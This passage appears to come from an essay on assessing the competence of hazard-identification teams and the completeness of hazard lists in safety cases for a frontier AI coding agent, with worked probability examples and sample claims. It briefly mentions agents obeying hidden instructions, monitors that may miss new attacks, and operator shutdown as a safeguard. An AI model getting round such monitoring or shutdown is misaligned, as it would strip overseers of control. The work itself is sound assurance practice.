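4. Teams that meet these conditions rarely miss an important hazard.
5. Therefore, the list probably contains every important hazard.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

### Testing the premises

The important words in the first premise are "of this agent", because an expert in ordinary network security may never have seen an agent obey a hidden instruction. An AI developer could record the competence each role needs, as British defence contractors must. The reviewer should then ask which kinds of hazard nobody on the team would have recognised.

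The second premise can fail even when the team is excellent. If the engineers supply an outdated description of the agent, the team will study a system that no longer exists. The team also needs to know about past warnings. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about a message board that other staff had seen. A reviewer can check which version the team studied, which tools were switched on, how many hours its members spent, and what they asked for but didn't get.

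The reviewer can test the third premise by looking for written disagreements and checking how the company handled them. If a team listed forty hazards and never argued with management, either management was unusually accommodating or people avoided disagreeing.

The fourth premise is about how often such teams succeed, so no fact about this team can establish it. Establishing it requires comparing earlier lists by similar teams for similar systems with the hazards that came to light later. The record outside AI isn't very encouraging. For example, nine of the 22 antibiotic incidents at the English hospitals were of kinds that neither team had listed.

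A short record without misses is also weak evidence. Suppose similar teams have faced ten important hazards and listed all ten. Teams that miss 26% of such hazards would still list all ten about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence, the company would need a record of 59 hazards in a row without a miss.

Those hazards would also have to come from similar systems. Two train doors built ten years apart have a lot in common, but a coding agent may have new tools and a new model after six months.

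### Where the claim belongs in a safety case

Evidence of competence is about people, but a safety case is supposed to show that a system is safe. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes splitting the case into two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls each hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument, including any claims about people and process.

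They complain that authors who mix the two tend to add anything that might bear on safety, which makes the case long and hides its gaps. Separating the two also removes most of the tension with Buhl and colleagues' view that a safety case must be about outcomes, because the safety argument is about the outcome and the team's competence supports one of its assumptions.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary insulin pump. The safety argument covers five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reactions. Wherever the reader has to accept something, such as the hazard list, they add a marker that links to part of the confidence argument. The part for the hazard list must show that it is "complete and correct".

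They don't work out how to show this. Their detailed example is about the pump's design document, and one doubt they consider is whether the word processor could have corrupted it. But the same method works for the hazard list. The company gives positive reasons to trust the list, identifies the remaining gaps in its knowledge, and explains why it can tolerate each one. A gap may be tolerable if filling it would probably reveal no problem, or if a problem there would do little damage to the rest of the argument.

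The word processor passes the second test because engineers who test the finished pump would notice an error in the document, but a missing hazard usually fails it because the company designs its tests and safeguards around the listed hazards.

General safeguards are an exception. An emergency brake stops a train whatever has gone wrong, and an operator who can quickly shut down the coding agent offers some protection against hazards nobody foresaw. Hawkins and colleagues also allow a company to address a gap by changing the system or limiting its use. If the agent can't place orders, the team can't have missed a hazard that depends on placing them. When a company can't find a competent biologist, changing or limiting the system may be better than hiring a mediocre one.

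### Looking for reasons to doubt it

Robin Bloomfield, who helped to create the role of independent safety auditor, later developed the Assurance 2.0 method with the computer scientist John Rushby. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they call for a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. The finished case records the defeaters that its authors have answered. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for a conclusion so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision. This standard is very demanding for a completeness claim, which one new hazard could overturn.

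Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this method to AI. They distinguish three kinds of defeater, which for the coding agent might look like this:

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | An engineer names an important hazard that isn't on the list |
| Undermining | The evidence | The biologist missed four of the six sessions |
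| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The team built its track record on chatbots, which can't place orders or run code |

Authors can easily overlook an undercutting defeater, because their evidence is true and only its relevance is in doubt.

Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. A company therefore can't make up for the missing biologist with an excellent security specialist. It has to answer the doubt, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

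A company that wants to release its agent isn't the best judge of what is wrong with its own safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, assurance written after the fact and safety cases produced as paperwork among the weaknesses of current practice. Hawkins wants people who write safety cases to look for ways the system may be unsafe.

Barrett and colleagues suggest four steps for finding doubts about a safety case. The company starts with a team from varied backgrounds. The team then attacks its own argument, for instance by imagining that the safety case has failed and asking why. Next, experts elsewhere in the company look for further doubts, and finally outsiders do. Barrett and colleagues compare this with a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are biased in opposite directions. One of their three recommendations is that developers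 involve external "safety-case red-teamers".

Their best example is an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system might launch by accident. Somebody involved partly credited the reviewers' different mindset, because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe. This is only one example, but it fits what happened when outsiders reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case. The comparison with a trial is weaker in one respect, because a prosecutor can usually force people to hand over evidence, while an outside red-teamer sees only what the developer agrees to show. The two sides' biases won't cancel out if one side has most of the information.

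### Trying to put a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days. This allowed one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch off the model. The argument had seven elements, including the supporting assumptions.

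They multiplied the confidence in all seven elements and found that each needed about 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With illustrative values between 60% and 90%, overall confidence was about 17%. They expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for frontier AI, since the data may not exist or may not apply to the future. They also cite interviews with 19 safety case practitioners, of whom 13 viewed such calculations negatively and one positively.

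The researchers estimated how likely it was that some of the doubts were justified by using a panel of 50 experts simulated by the language model GPT-4o mini. The panel gave a 66% probability to the doubt that evaluators might bias their tasks under pressure. The researchers ran the panel ten times, and the answers varied by only about four percentage points. They value this consistency because other people can reproduce it. But fifty copies of one model probably share many blind spots, so they could be consistently wrong. The panel did well on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, but there is no known answer against which to check its estimate about evaluators under pressure.

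In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend multiplying everything together as a general method, because the result is always very low and depends little on how good the argument is. They keep the calculation for some cases in which every step has to work, such as the seven-day claim.

A safety case that deals with hazards one by one needs a different calculation. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards together. The assessors are 90%, 95% and 80% confident that the system deals with each part:

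0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

They then multiply this 90.5% by their confidence that the division into parts is sound and leaves nothing out. The total is 89.6% if that confidence is 99%, and about 45% if it is 50%. In the second case, better tests of the listed hazards could raise the 90.5%, but the total could not exceed 50%.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Imagine a reviewer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the coding agent's list lacks an important hazard. This may sound pessimistic, but Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case should treat a system as unsafe until somebody makes a convincing argument that it isn't. A team then searches for missing hazards and finds none. If *p* is the reviewer's starting probability and *m* is the chance that the team would miss such a hazard, the new probability is:

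p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

With a 20% miss rate, this gives 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. The last column below multiplies the reviewer's confidence in the list by the 90.5% from the earlier example:

| What the reviewer knows | Chance that an important hazard is missing | Confidence in the whole case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has searched further | 50% | 45% |
| A team that misses 60% found nothing | 38% | 57% |
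| A team that misses 20% found nothing | 17% | 75% |
| A second team with the same blind spots also found nothing | 17% | 75% |
| A second, independent team that misses 20% also found nothing | 4% | 87% |

The second team may be just as competent in both of the last two rows. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about any two checks. If the checks are independent, the combined doubt is the product of the two doubts, but if one covers only what the other covers, it adds nothing. Two checks that each give 49% confidence could together give anything from 49% to 98%. Most real teams probably fall in between. If the second team would miss half of what the first team missed, the 17% falls to about 9%.

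These figures are based on a known miss rate, but a reviewer has to infer it from evidence of competence. Suppose the reviewer thinks the first team is equally likely to be a good one that misses 20% of hazards or a poor one that misses 60%. The average miss rate is then 40%, and if the team's search finds nothing, there is a 29% chance that a hazard is missing from the list.

If the company now hands over the members' CVs and the reviewer becomes 60% sure that the team is good, the 29% falls to 26%. If the company instead provides test results that make the reviewer 95% sure, it falls to 18%. No evidence about this team's competence could bring the figure below 17%, because even a good team misses one such hazard in five. To lower it further, the company needs a better search or a second team that thinks differently.

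The starting probability matters too. A reviewer who starts at 80%, perhaps because the agent is the first of its kind, would still be at 44% after the good team's search.

If the search finds an important hazard, the company can add it to the list and build a safeguard. That makes the agent safer, but the discovery is also evidence that the first list was poor, so the reviewer may reasonably expect more omissions.

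### Why nobody knows the miss rate of an AI team

No frontier model has a complete hazard list, so researchers can't calculate what share of the hazards a team missed. They could wait for incidents to reveal the missing entries, but some harms build up slowly, and people may never report others. The worst harms may be so rare that a team could overlook them for years without anyone finding out.

Developers also rarely publish a dated hazard list for a particular model. They publish broad threat categories, which are hard to compare with a real incident. For example, OpenAI had listed only part of the hazard behind the Hugging Face attack, so one judge might count the hazard as identified and another as missed. With one case, the estimated miss rate would be 0% or 100%, depending on the judge.

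A miss rate is also specific to a team, method and kind of system. If the company replaces its security specialist and gives the agent a payment tool, last year's figure may no longer apply.

Barrett and colleagues describe a related problem with their safety case, which relied on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, although nobody can be sure that a monitor will catch something unknown. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer would assess the remaining risk, which is difficult when nobody can describe the hazard. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the developer can argue that people will cope with whatever happens. A developer whose hazard team has an unknown miss rate has another reason to emphasize resilience.

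### Which evidence of competence is strongest?

The best evidence comes from watching a team find, or fail to find, hazards like the ones that matter. From weakest to strongest, a company could offer:

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| CVs | Members have worked in relevant fields | Ten years in a job may include no hazard identification |
| Training records | Members have learned a method, and perhaps passed an exam | The exam may involve a simple, familiar system |
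| Observed performance | The leader lets people speak, and members ask good questions | A well-run meeting can still miss a hazard, and people behave better when someone is watching |
| Seeded hazards | The team finds a known share of the problems that somebody planted | The person who planted them had to think of them first |
| Later incidents checked against earlier lists | The team listed the hazards that later caused trouble | Incidents take time, and people may disagree about what counts as a match |

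An outsider could seed hazards by changing the description of the agent before the team sees it. The changed description might give the test machine internet access or let the agent approve its own orders. The outsider keeps a private list of the changes and shares it with the team afterwards, so that nobody mistakes a planted hazard for a real one.

If the team finds 16 of 20 seeded hazards, its estimated miss rate is 20%. But with only 20 hazards, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%, so the reviewer can't be sure whether the team is good or mediocre. The true miss rate for unlisted hazards is probably higher than the estimate, because the outsider can't seed a hazard that nobody has thought of.

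Later incidents don't have this limitation, because nobody has to think of them in advance. To compare the list with them fairly, the company should save a dated copy before release and ask an outsider to decide which incidents match. Otherwise, the team might stretch a vague entry such as "unexpected behaviour" to cover almost any incident.

A new team can't have a record of later incidents, and a company can't wait three years for one before it releases a model. The company could start with seeded hazards and add the incident record as it grows. CVs are still useful for deciding whom to invite and for spotting gaps in the team's expertise, such as a lack of chemistry knowledge.

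### Two ways to write the claim

A poor competence claim for the coding agent might read:

> Our world-class team of independent experts followed a rigorous process and identified all significant risks.

A reviewer can't check any of this because the company doesn't name the experts, say what they are independent of, or describe the process. The company also claims that the list is complete, which no description of a team could establish.

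A better claim, with imaginary details, might read:

> Seven people spent 20 days looking for ways in which version 2.1 of the agent could cause serious harm through cyberattacks or laboratory orders. The agent could browse the web and run code. Annex A gives each person's name, relevant work, employer and attendance. Before the study, an outside firm planted 20 hazards in a description of a similar agent. The team found 16. Four members are our employees and own shares in the company. Every member could report directly to the board. Annex B lists each concern they raised, including two that management rejected, with the reasons. A second team from another organisation wrote its own list before it saw ours. It found three hazards we had missed, one of them serious, and we have added all three. No chemist took part, so we make no claim about chemical weapons. We don't claim that the list is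 complete. An operator can stop the agent within one minute, and every three months an outsider will compare the list with new incidents.

This version is longer and less flattering, but a reviewer can use it to ask what the four hazards the team missed had in common, and whether the serious hazard that only the second team found was of the same kind. They could read management's reasons for rejecting two concerns and speak to the people who raised them. They could also tell the company to find a chemist, or to block the agent from working on chemistry until one is found.
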